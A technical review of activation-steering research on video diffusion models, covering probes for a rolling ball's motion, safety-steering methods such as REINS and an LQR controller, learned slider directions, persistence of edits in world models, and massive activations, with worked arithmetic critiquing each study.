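The new camera angle was the hardest change for the disk probes. In Wan, they still scored 0.91 and 0.84 on the two components of direction, but their score on speed fell to 0.54, possibly because they measure movement across the picture rather than through the room. From the side, movement toward or away from the camera looks shorter. A scale factor can correct one component for this, but not speed, which combines both. A probe fitted to the side view scores 0.91 on speed, so the activations still encode it, but along a partly different direction in activation space.

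### Making the ball roll the other way

The team tried to make the ball roll right instead of left on the 52 seeds described earlier, where it had rolled left. The first frame shows the ball at rest, and the prompt is compatible with it leaving by either edge.

The steering direction comes from a new probe that reads all the tokens without averaging them, so it has a separate weight vector for each one. In the large Wan model, the probe has 32,760 vectors of 5,120 numbers each, or about 168 million weights. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, the team rotated each token's activation at one block toward that token's weight vector. Steering early makes sense because the motion heads that Corsetti and colleagues studied showed the direction of movement early in denoising.

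In two dimensions, take an activation $h = (1, 0)$ and a direction $d = (0, 1)$. They are 90° apart, so a fraction $\alpha = 0.2$ gives a turn of 18°. Spherical interpolation gives

$$h' = \frac{\sin 72^\circ}{\sin 90^\circ}\,h + \frac{\sin 18^\circ}{\sin 90^\circ}\,d = (0.951,\ 0.309)$$

which still has length 1. At the strength used for Wan, 0.275, the same pair would turn by almost 25°. This is a large change for a single block, and the team repeated it at ten steps.

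The length of $d$ also affects how far a token turns. Most tokens show only floor, and their weight vectors are close to zero. With $d = (0, 0.01)$, the formula gives (0.951, 0.003), so the token shrinks by 5% and hardly turns. Scaling the vectors to length 1 first turns the same token by the full 18°, toward a direction that may be mostly noise. The paper describes a rotation on the unit sphere, which suggests scaling first, but its formula uses unscaled vectors. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which version the team ran.

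| Model | Pushed right: rolls right | Prompt says right: rolls right | Pushed left: rolls right | Pushed left: still classified as left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 1.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

The push reversed the ball's motion in a third to a half of the clips. In CogVideoX and Open-Sora, it worked far better than changing the prompt to say that the ball leaves by the right edge. In Wan, its advantage over changing the prompt is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of clips are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance.

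The sample size is slightly unclear. None of 45%, 30% and 1.7% is a whole number of clips out of 52, but all three would fit a sample of 60. This hardly affects the conclusion, but the choice of settings might. The block and the strength differ between models, so the team presumably tuned them. If it did so on the test seeds, the success rates are somewhat too high.

A push to the left should leave a left-rolling ball rolling left, but in Open-Sora the software could classify only a third of the clips that way (last column). None rolled right, so the other two-thirds had no clear direction. The push may have broken these clips or, less seriously, made the ball leave the frame too soon for the software, which needs an unbroken track over at least 30% of the clip.

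If the rightward push made clips unclassifiable equally often, it would have reversed nearly all of Open-Sora's readable clips but only about 58% of Wan's. This can't be checked from the results table, because it combines the unsuccessful rightward pushes that left the ball rolling left with those that left no readable motion.

What the push does inside the network is also open to interpretation. The weights of a ridge probe are always a weighted sum of the activations it was trained on:

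$$w = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

where each row of $X$ is one clip's activations and $y$ holds the labels. With one clip of each kind, $w$ would simply point from the left-rolling clip's activations to the right-rolling clip's. The full set of weight vectors is therefore something like an average right-rolling clip minus an average left-rolling one, token by token. In the later frames, this difference includes a ball on the right and no ball on the left.

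The push might therefore work by adding faint traces of a ball to the right side of the later frames, much as patching would, instead of changing a general signal for "rolls right". The activations cause the change in motion either way, but only a general signal would mean that the model has a variable for direction, as the transfer results hint. To test this, the experimenters could push only the tokens around the ball's starting position in the first few latent frames. If the ball still reversed direction, added traces of it in later frames couldn't be the reason.

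### Why one vector for every token failed

A simpler method is to average the tokens, fit one probe and push every token along the same vector. Weak pushes of this kind did nothing, and strong ones ruined the clip. Kneifl and colleagues attribute this to the ball's small size. Suppose 30 of 1,000 tokens have a steering vector of length 1, all pointing the same way, and the rest have zero. The average vector has length 0.03. Applying it to all 1,000 tokens gives a total squared length of 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9, compared with 30 for the original vectors, so averaging keeps only 3% of the total squared length. The team measured about 3% for one real contrast between movements.

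Restoring the push at the ball to its full strength would mean making the average vector about 33 times longer, which would push the other 970 tokens just as hard. In practice, the clip smeared or the whole view panned before the ball changed course. Averaging also cancels signals with opposite signs, such as "more ball here" on the right and "less ball here" on the left. The team also suspects that a few very large activations interfere with the uniform push.

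Still, a uniform push can have a strong effect on a video model. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied models that other teams had tuned by reinforcement learning. They froze the untuned versions and added vectors to the outputs of the blocks, using the same vectors for every token, prompt and seed. In the small Wan 2.1 model, this recovered 111.9% of the tuned model's gain on a score that predicts human preferences. In a version of Wan 2.2 trained on visual puzzles, it recovered 89.8% of the gain in puzzle score.

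Meral and colleagues used separate vectors for each block and each half of the schedule, and optimised them so that the frozen model's predicted velocity matched the tuned model's. Vectors obtained by averaging the difference between the two models' activations recovered only about 60% of the gain in both cases.

One averaged vector at one block failed to reverse the rolling ball, but other uniform vectors might succeed. The ball may still be harder to steer than a preference score, because the score can rise through changes to the whole picture, while the ball's direction depends on a few tokens. Optimising uniform vectors at every block to match the velocities of right-rolling clips would show whether the averaging or the ball's small size was the main obstacle.

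### Steering networks that only encode video

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports similar experiments on video encoders, which turn a clip into activations but don't generate one. In the encoder V-JEPA 2, speed was readable from the first layers, while direction became readable only about a third of the way through. Information about direction then spread across the frame. It could be read from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other. In the generators, information about the ball's motion was instead concentrated at the ball.

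The difference may come from the training task. A generator predicts a velocity for each token, and tokens far from the ball can show the floor correctly without information about where the ball is heading. V-JEPA has to predict the features of hidden patches, so having the motion available in every token may help.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* also found motion direction encoded many times over. In the middle layers, the researchers could fit a probe, remove its direction from the activations and fit another roughly 40 to 50 times before probes could no longer detect the direction of motion. This explains the earlier result that steering with one to five probes hardly changed a separate probe's output, while steering with 20 worked. If an encoder stores a quantity in 20 copies and a probe averages them, changing one copy moves the probe's output only a twentieth as far as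 changing all of them.

But a later layer that used only that one copy would respond fully, so changing the network's behaviour may take a different number of directions than changing a probe's reading. The encoder experiment couldn't test this, because it steered the activations at layer 8 and measured the result on those same activations, not on the response of any later layer.

The same problem affects *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026). Alam trained a plausibility probe on the encoder VideoMAE, like the probes that Esmati and colleagues fitted to generators, and used its unit-length weight vector $v$ as the steering direction for every token. At a strength of 5, the probe classified all 72 test videos as impossible when the push was positive and all of them as possible when it was negative.

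For a push at layer 5, where the probe also reads the activations, simple arithmetic guarantees this. The probe averages the tokens into a vector $f$ and computes $w \cdot f + b$, with $w = \lVert w\rVert v$. Adding $\alpha v$ to every token adds $\alpha v$ to the average, and the score becomes

$$w \cdot (f + \alpha v) + b = w \cdot f + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

A large enough $\alpha$ therefore changes the probe's classification of any video, whether or not the network uses the direction. A uniform vector succeeds here and fails in the generators because the probe measures only an average over tokens, and a uniform vector is the most efficient way to move that average.

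Alam reports that pushes at layers 0 to 5 flipped verdicts while pushes at layers 6 to 11 flipped none, and concludes that the effect is localised in the early and middle layers. But the probe always reads layer 5, so pushes at later layers can't change its verdict, wherever the network represents plausibility. The pushes at layers 0 to 4 do show that a change persists through the next few layers, which is a much weaker result.

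Alam also found a 90° angle between the plausibility direction and left–right motion, and interprets this as a sign that the encoder keeps the two separate. However, the angle between two random directions in a 768-dimensional space is usually within a few degrees of 90°, so we would expect this result for any two unrelated directions.

### From left and right to speed, gravity and laws

Kneifl and colleagues' experiment is stronger because the outcome is a finished video, evaluated by software that has no access to the activations. But left or right is easy to control, because the prompt allows both and the models can already generate both. The push may only need to determine which of the two appears. Speed doesn't come down to two such outcomes, so to show control of it, an experimenter would need to make the ball roll steadily faster as the push gets stronger, without changing its direction.

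The team couldn't do this with its probes. The probes for speed and gravity score well only on averaged activations, which give the kind of vector that failed to steer. Probes with a separate vector for each token would avoid the averaging, but they failed for speed and gravity because they had too many weights to train on so few clips.

*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (2026) suggests that speed can be steered in at least some video models. The paper reports cases in which a model followed an object's colour and generated slow motion where fast motion was correct. An edit to a few internal dimensions, predicted from simple physical variables, restored the fast motion in the decoded video. The edit worked only up to a certain depth in the network. Such edits also transferred between independently trained models. However, these results don't show that a probe's own direction for speed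 would work in Wan.

The probe results for gravity are easy to overinterpret. The simulated gravity varied between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², some 40 to 70 times weaker than on Earth, so the balls drift along slow arcs. The probe measures how strongly the path in each clip bends downward, which doesn't require the model to have any expectation about how fast things normally fall. Steering gravity would mean bending the arc more sharply without changing the ball's launch speed or angle.

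As Kneifl and colleagues point out, their probes read physical states and don't test whether the laws connecting those states hold inside the model. A collision could provide such a test. When a ball rolling at 0.10 m/s hits an identical stationary ball head-on and no energy is lost, the first ball stops and the second leaves at 0.10 m/s. If a push on the tokens before the collision raises the first ball's speed to 0.12 m/s, the second ball should also leave at 0.12 m/s if the model follows conservation of momentum and energy. If it still leaves at 0.10 m/s, the push has changed the first ball's motion but not its effect on the second.

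## Steering concepts and tracking how the effect spreads

A simulator can supply the exact speed of a ball, but not how violent a scene is or how old a person looks. To find a direction for a concept like these, experimenters compare activations from examples that have it with activations from examples that don't. The simplest choice is the difference between the two averages:

$$d = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

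Adding a multiple of $d$ during generation should strengthen the concept, and subtracting one should weaken it. But $d$ also contains everything else that distinguishes the two sets. If the violent clips are mostly dark and the peaceful ones mostly bright, steering away from violence will also brighten the picture.

*Pulling The REINS* (Kundu, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses a single direction to steer video models away from unsafe content. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim, but its controller, LA-LQR, adjusts the steering as generation proceeds. *TokenDial* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2026) trains directions that work as sliders for attributes such as age or speed.

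| | REINS | LA-LQR | TokenDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | 500 generated clips with labels from a safety classifier | 20 pairs of contrasting prompts | Training against video-understanding networks |
| Activations changed | All video tokens after one middle block | Prompt vectors at every block, in the main tests | All video tokens, with a separate vector for each block |
| Denoising steps | First half | All four | All |
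| Strength | Constant | Depends on the distance from a target | Constant inside the network, scaled in the velocity |
| Main measurements | Safety rate, picture and motion quality | Violation rate, similarity to the unsteered clip, consistency, motion | Steady change in the attribute, preservation of everything else |

### One push in a middle block

To calibrate REINS, Kundu and colleagues generate clips from 500 prompts that tend to produce unsafe content, and a classifier labels each clip safe or unsafe. For each clip, they average the residual stream after one block over all tokens and the first half of the denoising steps, which gives a vector $r_i$. Supervised principal component analysis then finds the unit direction along which these vectors depend most on the labels.

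With yes-or-no labels, this is simpler than it sounds. Write $y_i = 1$ for a safe clip and 0 for an unsafe one, $N$ for the number of clips and $p$ for the share that are safe. The method's answer is the vector

$$\sum_i (y_i - p)\,r_i = N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{safe}} - \bar r_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

scaled to length 1, which is the difference between averages again. The paper's appendix describes a more elaborate version that combines six components into one direction and computes it separately for each step. Yes-or-no labels yield only one component, so that version would need the classifier's scores for separate categories of harm.

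During generation, REINS adds the direction $\delta$ to every token $j$ and then rescales each channel $c$, so that its length over all tokens stays the same:

$$\tilde h_j = h_j + \lambda\,\delta, \qquad \hat h_{j,c} = \tilde h_{j,c}\;\frac{\lVert h_{\cdot,c}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde h_{\cdot,c}\rVert}$$

The rescaling prevents oversaturated colours, but a strong push can still erase most of the difference between tokens. Suppose a channel has the values (1, −1, 1, −1) over four tokens. Adding 1 and rescaling gives (1.41, 0, 1.41, 0). Adding 10 and rescaling gives (1.09, 0.90, 1.09, 0.90), which has the original length, but the gap between neighbouring tokens has shrunk from 2 to about 0.2.

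REINS applies the same push to both guidance runs, because steering only one of them damaged the picture. Averaged over nine models, it raised the share of safe clips from 51% to 74% on SafeSora, a collection of safety-critical prompts, and from 25% to 46% on a second benchmark, SafeWatch-Bench. In the small Wan 2.1 model, the SafeSora figure rose from 52% to 72%.

A model that predicts human preferences compared each steered clip with its matched baseline. In the small Wan model, the steered clips won 51.5% of the comparisons on picture quality and 80% on motion. Steered clips did worse in other models. In the three that start from an image, the steered SafeSora clips won only 12% to 20% of the comparisons on picture quality.

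A high safety rate can also result from damaged video. Labels became easier to predict from activations in deeper blocks, but steering worked best about halfway through the network. In late blocks, the safety rate reached 100% because the clips collapsed, leaving nothing the classifier would flag as unsafe. The team used the same strength $\lambda$ in every block for this comparison. Since activations differ in size between blocks, some of the differences in steering results may come from how large the push was relative to the activations.

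It is unclear whether the direction corresponds to a concept of safety inside the model. The results held up under a second classifier that was not used to find the direction, so they don't depend on one classifier's quirks. The direction also worked without refitting on prompts written to evade filters, where it raised the share of safe outputs from 42% to 79%. But the comparisons don't include a random direction of equal length in the same block. "Safe" also covers the absence of very different things, from nudity to gore, and a push toward calmer scenes with fewer people might reduce them all. Steering harmless prompts for a rugby match or a crowded market would test this explanation. If the tackles and crowds also disappeared, it would be wrong to call the direction "safety".

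A uniform push probably works better here than it did on the rolling ball because the subject and mood of a scene affect many tokens.

### Why a constant push can overshoot

As a push spreads through later blocks and denoising steps, its effect can grow or shrink. Suppose each block multiplies the strength of a concept by 1.2 and the experimenter adds 1 after each of ten blocks. The total is not 10 but

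$$1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + \dots + 1.2^9 \approx 26$$

If each block instead shrinks the concept to 0.8 of its strength, the same pushes add up to only about 4.5. A constant strength can therefore be too much for one prompt and too little for another if the network amplifies the concept differently for each. REINS limits the problem by pushing in one block and stopping halfway, but it still needed very different strengths for different models, from 5 for the small Wan to 410 for a version of CogVideoX.

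Hong and colleagues treat generation as a system to control, much as an engineer would treat a vehicle that has to stay on course. Each block at each denoising step is one moment $s$. They measure how far the activations are from where they should be, $\delta z_s$, and choose the pushes $u_s$ that minimise

$$\sum_s \Big(Q\,\lVert \delta z_s\rVert^2 + R\,\lVert u_s\rVert^2\Big), \qquad \text{where } \delta z_{s+1} \approx A_s\,\delta z_s + B_s\,u_s$$

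$Q$ sets the penalty for missing the target, and $R$ sets the penalty for pushing. The matrix $A_s$ describes how a deviation passes through the next block, and $B_s$ describes how a push affects that deviation. This is a standard problem called the linear-quadratic regulator.

In a two-block example, the target is 10, the concept starts at 0, and the second block multiplies it by 1.2. If only the final error counts and $Q = R = 1$, the controller minimizes $(10 - 1.2u_1 - u_2)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$. The best pushes are $u_1 = 3.5$ and $u_2 = 2.9$, which bring the concept to 7.1. The first push is larger because the second block amplifies it, and the concept stays below 10 because the objective also penalizes large pushes. Reducing that penalty to $R = 0.1$ brings the concept to 9.6.

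The full matrix $A_s$ is far too large to use with the real system. In the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 model, a 41-frame clip has 87.9 million activation values after each block, so one matrix would take over 30 petabytes. The team therefore records the activation differences for 20 pairs of prompts and keeps the 64 directions that account for most of their variation. These directions capture a large share of the differences in most blocks, but the team chose them from the same 20 pairs, so new pairs would be a better test.

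With the matrices $K_s$ that solve the control problem, the push is

$$u_s = \big(\beta_s^{*} - v_s\cdot z_s\big)\,K_s\,v_s$$

where $z_s$ is the activation in the reduced space, $v_s$ the concept direction and $\beta_s^{*}$ the target. If the reading $v_s \cdot z_s$ is already at the target, the push is zero. A constant push has no such brake.

The target is questionable, though, because the team sets $\beta_s^{*}$ to a multiple of the average *difference* between the paired prompts, while $v_s \cdot z_s$ is an absolute reading. If the readings are 10 for one set of prompts and 8 for the other, the difference is 2, which is below both. The formula makes sense if the readings are roughly centred on zero. Otherwise, the multiplier has to make up for the offset. The team used multipliers from 1 to 5.

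### Is the response linear?

The approach assumes that $A_s$ and $B_s$ predict the response well enough and that one set of matrices works for every prompt. To test the second assumption, Hong and colleagues computed $A_s$ for 20 prompts at three depths. The matrices differed from one another much less than random matrices do.

This is weak support, because the matrices for two prompts could look alike even if the block's contributions were unrelated. A transformer block adds its output to the stream it receives, so its matrix is the identity plus the block's own contribution, and the identity is the same for every prompt. In 64 dimensions, the identity has a length of 8 (the root of the sum of its squared entries). If the block's contributions for two prompts each have length 2 and are unrelated, the two matrices differ by about 2.8, or 34% of their length, compared with about 141% for two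 unrelated random matrices.

A direct test would push by the amount used in practice and compare the change with the prediction:

$$\frac{\lVert f(x, u) - f(x, 0) - B\,u\rVert}{\lVert f(x, u) - f(x, 0)\rVert}$$

Here $f(x, u)$ is the next activation after a push $u$, and 0 means a perfect prediction. The matrices $B_s$ matter at least as much as $A_s$, because the main experiments push the prompt vectors fed to cross-attention. The team used fast versions of Wan and HunyuanVideo-1.5 that take only four denoising steps, so prediction errors could accumulate more in a longer run.

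### What the controller achieved

On T2VSafetyBench, another set of harmful prompts, the controller lowered the share of Wan clips with prohibited content from 36.9% to 14.6%, as judged by GPT-4o. The best of three earlier methods lowered it to 26.1%. In HunyuanVideo-1.5, the average on SafeSora prompts fell from 31.5% to 12.2%.

The team calls the method minimally invasive, but its objective penalises the size of the push to the prompt vectors rather than the size of the change in the clip. To measure the change in the clip, the team had GPT-4o describe the steered and unsteered clips and compared the descriptions. Similarity averaged 0.61 for the controller and 0.67 to 0.83 for the other methods. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a method that removes more prohibited content has to change more. For gore, though, similarity fell to 0.41.

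For animal-abuse prompts in HunyuanVideo-1.5, the share of clips with large movements dropped from 96% to 59%. Subject consistency rose from 0.951 to 0.975, as it tends to when clips have little motion. In most other categories, motion held steady or increased.

None of the three earlier methods adds the same directions to the same prompt vectors at a constant strength, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the feedback. They are even weaker evidence about concepts in the video transformer, because the controller reads video activations but mostly changes the prompt vectors that the transformer receives, which a different prompt would also change. When the team steered only the video tokens to make a scene redder, the scene became redder, but artefacts appeared more easily.

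Some prompt pairs are also more closely matched than others. The two nudity prompts differ by one word, but one animal abuse pair contrasts a man kicking a dog in a dimly lit yard with a man playing fetch in a sunny one, so the direction must encode lighting and mood as well as cruelty.

### Sliders, learned and random

TokenDial trains a vector $\Delta$ for each block, with the video model frozen, until adding it has the desired effect, rather than finding a direction in existing activations. For appearance, a separate network encodes the clips with and without $\Delta$ added, and training aligns the change in the encoding with a target such as the difference between "hot" and "cold". A penalty based on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance between images, discourages other changes.

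For speed, the team measures a motion field $m$ and minimises

$$\lVert m(\Delta) - \gamma\,\bar m(\Delta)\rVert^2$$

where $\bar m$ has the same value as $m$ but training treats it as a constant. If $\gamma$ is 1.5 and the motion is 2, the target is 3. Once the motion reaches 3, the target becomes 4.5. The gradient is $(1-\gamma)$ times that of $\lVert m\rVert^2$, so $\gamma$ sets the direction and force of the pull rather than a final speed. The team chose a moving target because a fixed reference would fall out of step with a clip that speeds up.

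Large multiples of $\Delta$ ruined the clips. TokenDial therefore keeps the push inside the network at its trained size and scales its effect on the velocity:

$$u = u_{\text{guided}} + s_{\text{edit}}\,\big[u(c,\Delta) - u(c)\big]$$

Here $u_{\text{guided}}$ is the velocity after ordinary guidance. If the push changes one component of the velocity by 0.2, setting $s_{\text{edit}} = 3$ changes it by 0.6 without sending larger activations through the blocks. This takes a third pass per step. It avoids overshoot within a pass, but each step still starts from a latent that earlier steps have pushed. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues report that the method gives stronger control and preserves the rest of the clip better than earlier sliders and video editors, in both metrics and human studies.

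The most useful observation for interpretability is that some random vectors, added at increasing strengths before any training, acted as rough sliders. One seemed to make a person look older, although glasses, background and motion changed as well. A smooth change in a recognisable attribute is therefore not enough to show that a direction has a special role in the model. Training produces a cleaner vector, but it could arrive at any of the many that satisfy the loss. Training the same slider several times from different starting points would show whether it finds the same direction each time.

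### A safety direction from a language model

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, took the direction from a different model altogether. They gave a language model, such as Llama 3.1, 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and averaged the differences between its final activations. They then fitted a map $T$ from the language model's activations to those of a generator's text encoder, using about 27,000 harmless texts, and moved the direction across:

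$$v_{\text{target}} \propto T(v_{\text{source}})$$

For video, the team added the mapped direction to every text token in umT5, the text encoder of Wan 2.2, and checked four frames of each clip for unsafe content. With Llama and a map that only rotates the activations, the rate of unsafe content was about 7%, compared with about 75% when the direction was reversed at strength 3. Reversing the direction pushes toward unsafe content, so the drop from the unsteered model is smaller than these figures suggest.

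The image results allow a better comparison because the team also tested random directions and a "native" direction computed from unsafe prompts in the target encoder.

| Direction | FLUX.1 Schnell: unsafe images | FLUX.1 Schnell: match with prompt | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe images | Z-Image-Turbo: match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 0.319 | 30.4% | 0.319 |
| Random | 28.1% | 0.313 | 17.1% | 0.274 |
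| Native | 8.5% | 0.306 | 9.1% | 0.288 |
| From Llama, rotation | 3.8% | 0.308 | 0.2% | 0.249 |
| From Llama, ridge regression | 11.0% | 0.306 | 10.5% | 0.287 |

In FLUX.1 Schnell, the random direction did almost nothing, so the transferred direction carries specific information. In Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction removed 44% of the unsafe images, evidently by damaging them. The rotation was near-perfect on safety, but its images matched the prompts worst. The ridge-regression map is the fairest test in this model, and it gives nearly the same safety and the same prompt match as the native direction.

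So a language model and a text encoder arrange harmful and harmless text in related ways. This may not be specific to safety. If $T$ translates ordinary text well and also works on unsafe text, it will carry over the difference between any two kinds of text, such as text about cats and text about dogs. The harmless texts included Wikipedia articles, some of which describe wars and crimes, so $T$ may have been fitted on some of the relevant vocabulary.

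The team changed the text encoder's output, so the video transformer responded as it would to any change of prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether Wan's video activations share a safety direction with a language model. One could test this stronger claim by fitting the map to the video tokens of a middle block, using harmless clips, and comparing the transferred direction with one from REINS.

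Separate directions for each category of harm also gave a better trade-off in FLUX.1 Schnell than one overall direction, at least when the team used the benchmark's labels to choose among them. This result fits a text encoder that represents several harmful concepts separately better than one that represents safety along a single axis.

### What remains after the push stops

REINS stops steering halfway through denoising, when Wan's latent is still mostly noise, yet the finished clips are safer. Kundu and colleagues score only the finished clips, so it is unclear whether the later steps amplify, preserve or partly undo the change.

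In *world models*, which predict the next frame of a game from earlier frames and the player's action, each prediction becomes part of the input to the next one. A correction to one frame can therefore help later frames or fade away. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which happens in three models. Only DIAMOND uses diffusion. DreamerV3 has a recurrent memory, and STORM uses a transformer over compressed frames.

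The team let a model predict four frames, changed its activations while it predicted one more, and then left it alone for eight. A second run with the same actions and noise had no change. With $q(h)$ as the accuracy of the frame $h$ places after the edited one, the sustained gain is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\big[q_{\text{edited}}(h) - q_{\text{untouched}}(h)\big]$$

leaving out frames that can't be scored. The reference intervention is a patch that replaces the activations with those the model computes from the real frames. In DIAMOND, it replaces all 262,144 values in the last upsampling block of the U-Net at each of the three denoising steps for that frame. The team also fitted ten kinds of edit that don't have access to the correct activations, including average differences, probe directions and small trained networks. The table gives the gains in DIAMOND in percentage points.

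| Game | Patch: edited frame | Patch: average of next eight | Patch: eighth frame | Best fitted edit: average of next eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter (survival on a grid) | 15.2 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| CoinRun (jumping between platforms) | 7.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The patch's benefit fades in two games but grows in Cartpole, perhaps because a small error in the pole's angle gets worse with time, so correcting it early helps more in later frames. In CoinRun, the gain in the eighth frame is within the range of chance. Across the three models and three games, the patch had a positive sustained gain in all nine combinations and beat the best fitted edit in eight.

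Adding the average correction, the closest equivalent to the directions in this section, gained at most 0.3 points in DIAMOND. Constant directions could still work. A game frame needs a specific repair, such as moving one platform, and averaging many repairs cancels most of it. The team also limited the size of the edits and had only 15 to 36 training events per game. For one trained edit in Crafter, even the patch's own direction helped little at that edit's size, so a better direction alone wouldn't have been enough.

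To find out how the effect persists, Yao and colleagues restored parts of the later input to their values in the untouched run. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest generated frame removed most of the later gain, while restoring the three frames before it removed much less. DIAMOND carries forward only its last four frames, so the correction persists because it is visible in the picture. Its persistence isn't evidence that the network stores a concept in memory. In DreamerV3, the effect disappeared when the team restored the recurrent memory, so the correction does persist inside that model.

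Yao and colleagues also trained one kind of edit to improve the next four frames instead of the edited frame. In DIAMOND, this raised the sustained gain in Cartpole from 0.3 to 3.2 points. In CoinRun, it turned a 0.4-point gain into a 1.2-point loss and made the edited frame 8.7 points worse. Training on later frames improved the sustained gain in five of the nine combinations.

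## Changing a few very large activations

Steering changes a token's whole activation vector, but in a video transformer one entry of that vector can outweigh all the others combined. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues studied such entries, called massive activations, in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026). Massive activations are far larger than the other values and appear only in a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream.

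To find these dimensions, the team ran each model on 100 prompts and recorded the largest absolute value that each dimension reached on any token. They called a dimension massive if its peak was more than 50 times the average peak. At block 15 and denoising step 5, four models each had exactly one massive dimension.

| Model | Massive dimension | Peak value | Multiple of the average peak |
|---|---|---|---|
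| Wan 2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | 1188 of 1,536 | 45.4 | 58 |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion) | 1938 of 3,072 | 63.3 | 84 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 1982 of 3,072 | 412.5 | 100 |
| LTX-2 | 3999 of 4,096 | 321.0 | 110 |

In the small Wan model, the next candidate, dimension 71, peaks at only 4.9. The massive values are largest early in denoising and shrink as it proceeds.

### Peaks at the start and the borders

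The size of the massive value depends on a token's position in the clip. It is highest in the first latent frame, where it averages 19% more than in a typical later frame, and it also rises along the borders of every latent frame. However, 18% of first-frame tokens and 34% of border tokens have a value below the median for interior tokens. Both figures would be 50% if position made no difference.

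Cheng and colleagues trace the pattern to the video autoencoder. Near the edge of a picture, a convolution extends past the last pixel, and the encoder fills the missing positions with zeros. For example, if every pixel in a picture is 6, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels gives 6 in the middle but (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4 at the edge. The team encoded eight videos with no spatial detail and found that the latents were weaker along the border. Something similar happens at the start of a clip, because the encoder's convolutions extend only backward in time and nothing comes before the first frame.

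To measure how much each latent frame contributes, the team replaced every position in it with the frame's average, decoded the result, and added up the changes in the video frames it represents. Doing this to the first latent frame had about 26% of the effect of doing it to a typical later one. The first latent frame represents one video frame and each of the others represents four, so we would expect about 25% even without any padding. The first latent frame has less to encode mainly because the autoencoder groups frames this way.

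Text-to-video generation doesn't run the encoder, so padding can affect massive activations only through training. Cheng and colleagues propose that the transformer learns to treat the weaker positions differently and locates them through RoPE, the position encoding. They tested the role of RoPE by shifting every row's position code by half the frame's height, which moved the peaks from the top and bottom rows to the middle. When two or four latent frames shared one time code, the high first-frame values spread over two or four frames.

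The position codes therefore determine where the peaks appear, but almost nothing else could have at step 5, because RoPE is the Wan transformer's only source of position and the latent is still nearly all noise. The link to padding remains a correlation, although the team also found it with the autoencoders of Wan 2.2 and LTX-2. Training two small models on latents from encoders that pad differently would show whether the link is causal.

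### How one large entry shrinks the others

In 100 pairs of clips from the small Wan model, the team then erased or enlarged the massive value itself, in dimension 1188, at first-frame and border tokens in block 9. During the first ten denoising steps, they measured how much block 10 added to those tokens. Erasing the value made self-attention and the feed-forward network add more. The more the team enlarged it, the less each added.

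Normalisation explains this. A block rescales each token to a standard size before self-attention and again before the feed-forward network. The simplest version, which LTX-2 uses, divides each entry by the token's root mean square. For a token with entries (1, −1, 1, 5), the mean square is (1 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 7, so normalisation divides each entry by √7 ≈ 2.65.

| Large entry | Token before | Token after |
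|---|---|---|
| Erased | (1, −1, 1, 0) | (1.15, −1.15, 1.15, 0) |
| Unchanged | (1, −1, 1, 5) | (0.38, −0.38, 0.38, 1.89) |
| Doubled | (1, −1, 1, 10) | (0.20, −0.20, 0.20, 1.97) |

The first three entries are the same in every row before normalisation, but afterwards they differ almost sixfold between the top row and the bottom one. If the massive entry has size $A$ and the squares of the other entries add up to $E$, the others shrink by the factor

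$$\rho(A) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + A^2/E}}$$

compared with a token whose massive entry is zero. Wan and CogVideoX use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the token's mean. This shifts all the ordinary entries equally, and the differences between them shrink by nearly the same factor.

The published peaks allow a rough estimate for the small Wan model. The average peak is 45.4/58.3, or about 0.78. If a token's 1,535 ordinary entries all had that size, their squares would add up to about 930, while the square of the massive entry, 45.4, is about 2,060. The massive entry would then shrink the others to 56% of the size they would otherwise have. Ordinary entries are usually below their peaks, so the real effect at such a token is probably stronger. The block adds its smaller output to the unscaled token, so the token changes less from one block to the next.

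The massive entry may do more than damping. In the same estimate, the entry is still about 32 after normalisation, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary entry. Unless the next layer gives it very little weight, it also adds a large, nearly constant vector to what that layer computes, and erasing dimension 1188 removes this vector too.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence on this point in language models, which also have dimensions with very large values on most tokens. The learned normalisation weights for these dimensions are tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1, so the large value affects the scale of the other activations but is itself reduced to almost nothing. They also trained a model with a small gate after each normalisation, which gave the network another way to rescale its activations. The largest activation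 fell from 2,800 to 430, and the training loss improved slightly. This suggests that the large values did not carry information about the text, since a gate would have been a poor substitute for it. The corresponding weights in Wan would show whether the same is true of dimension 1188.

### Structured Activation Steering

Cheng and colleagues use the damping to improve clips. Their method, Structured Activation Steering (STAS), takes the largest value of the massive dimension $d$ over all tokens as its reference and sets the selected tokens to a multiple of it:

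$$r_d = \max_j |h_{j,d}|, \qquad h_{i,d} \leftarrow \alpha\, r_d\,\mathrm{sign}(h_{i,d})$$

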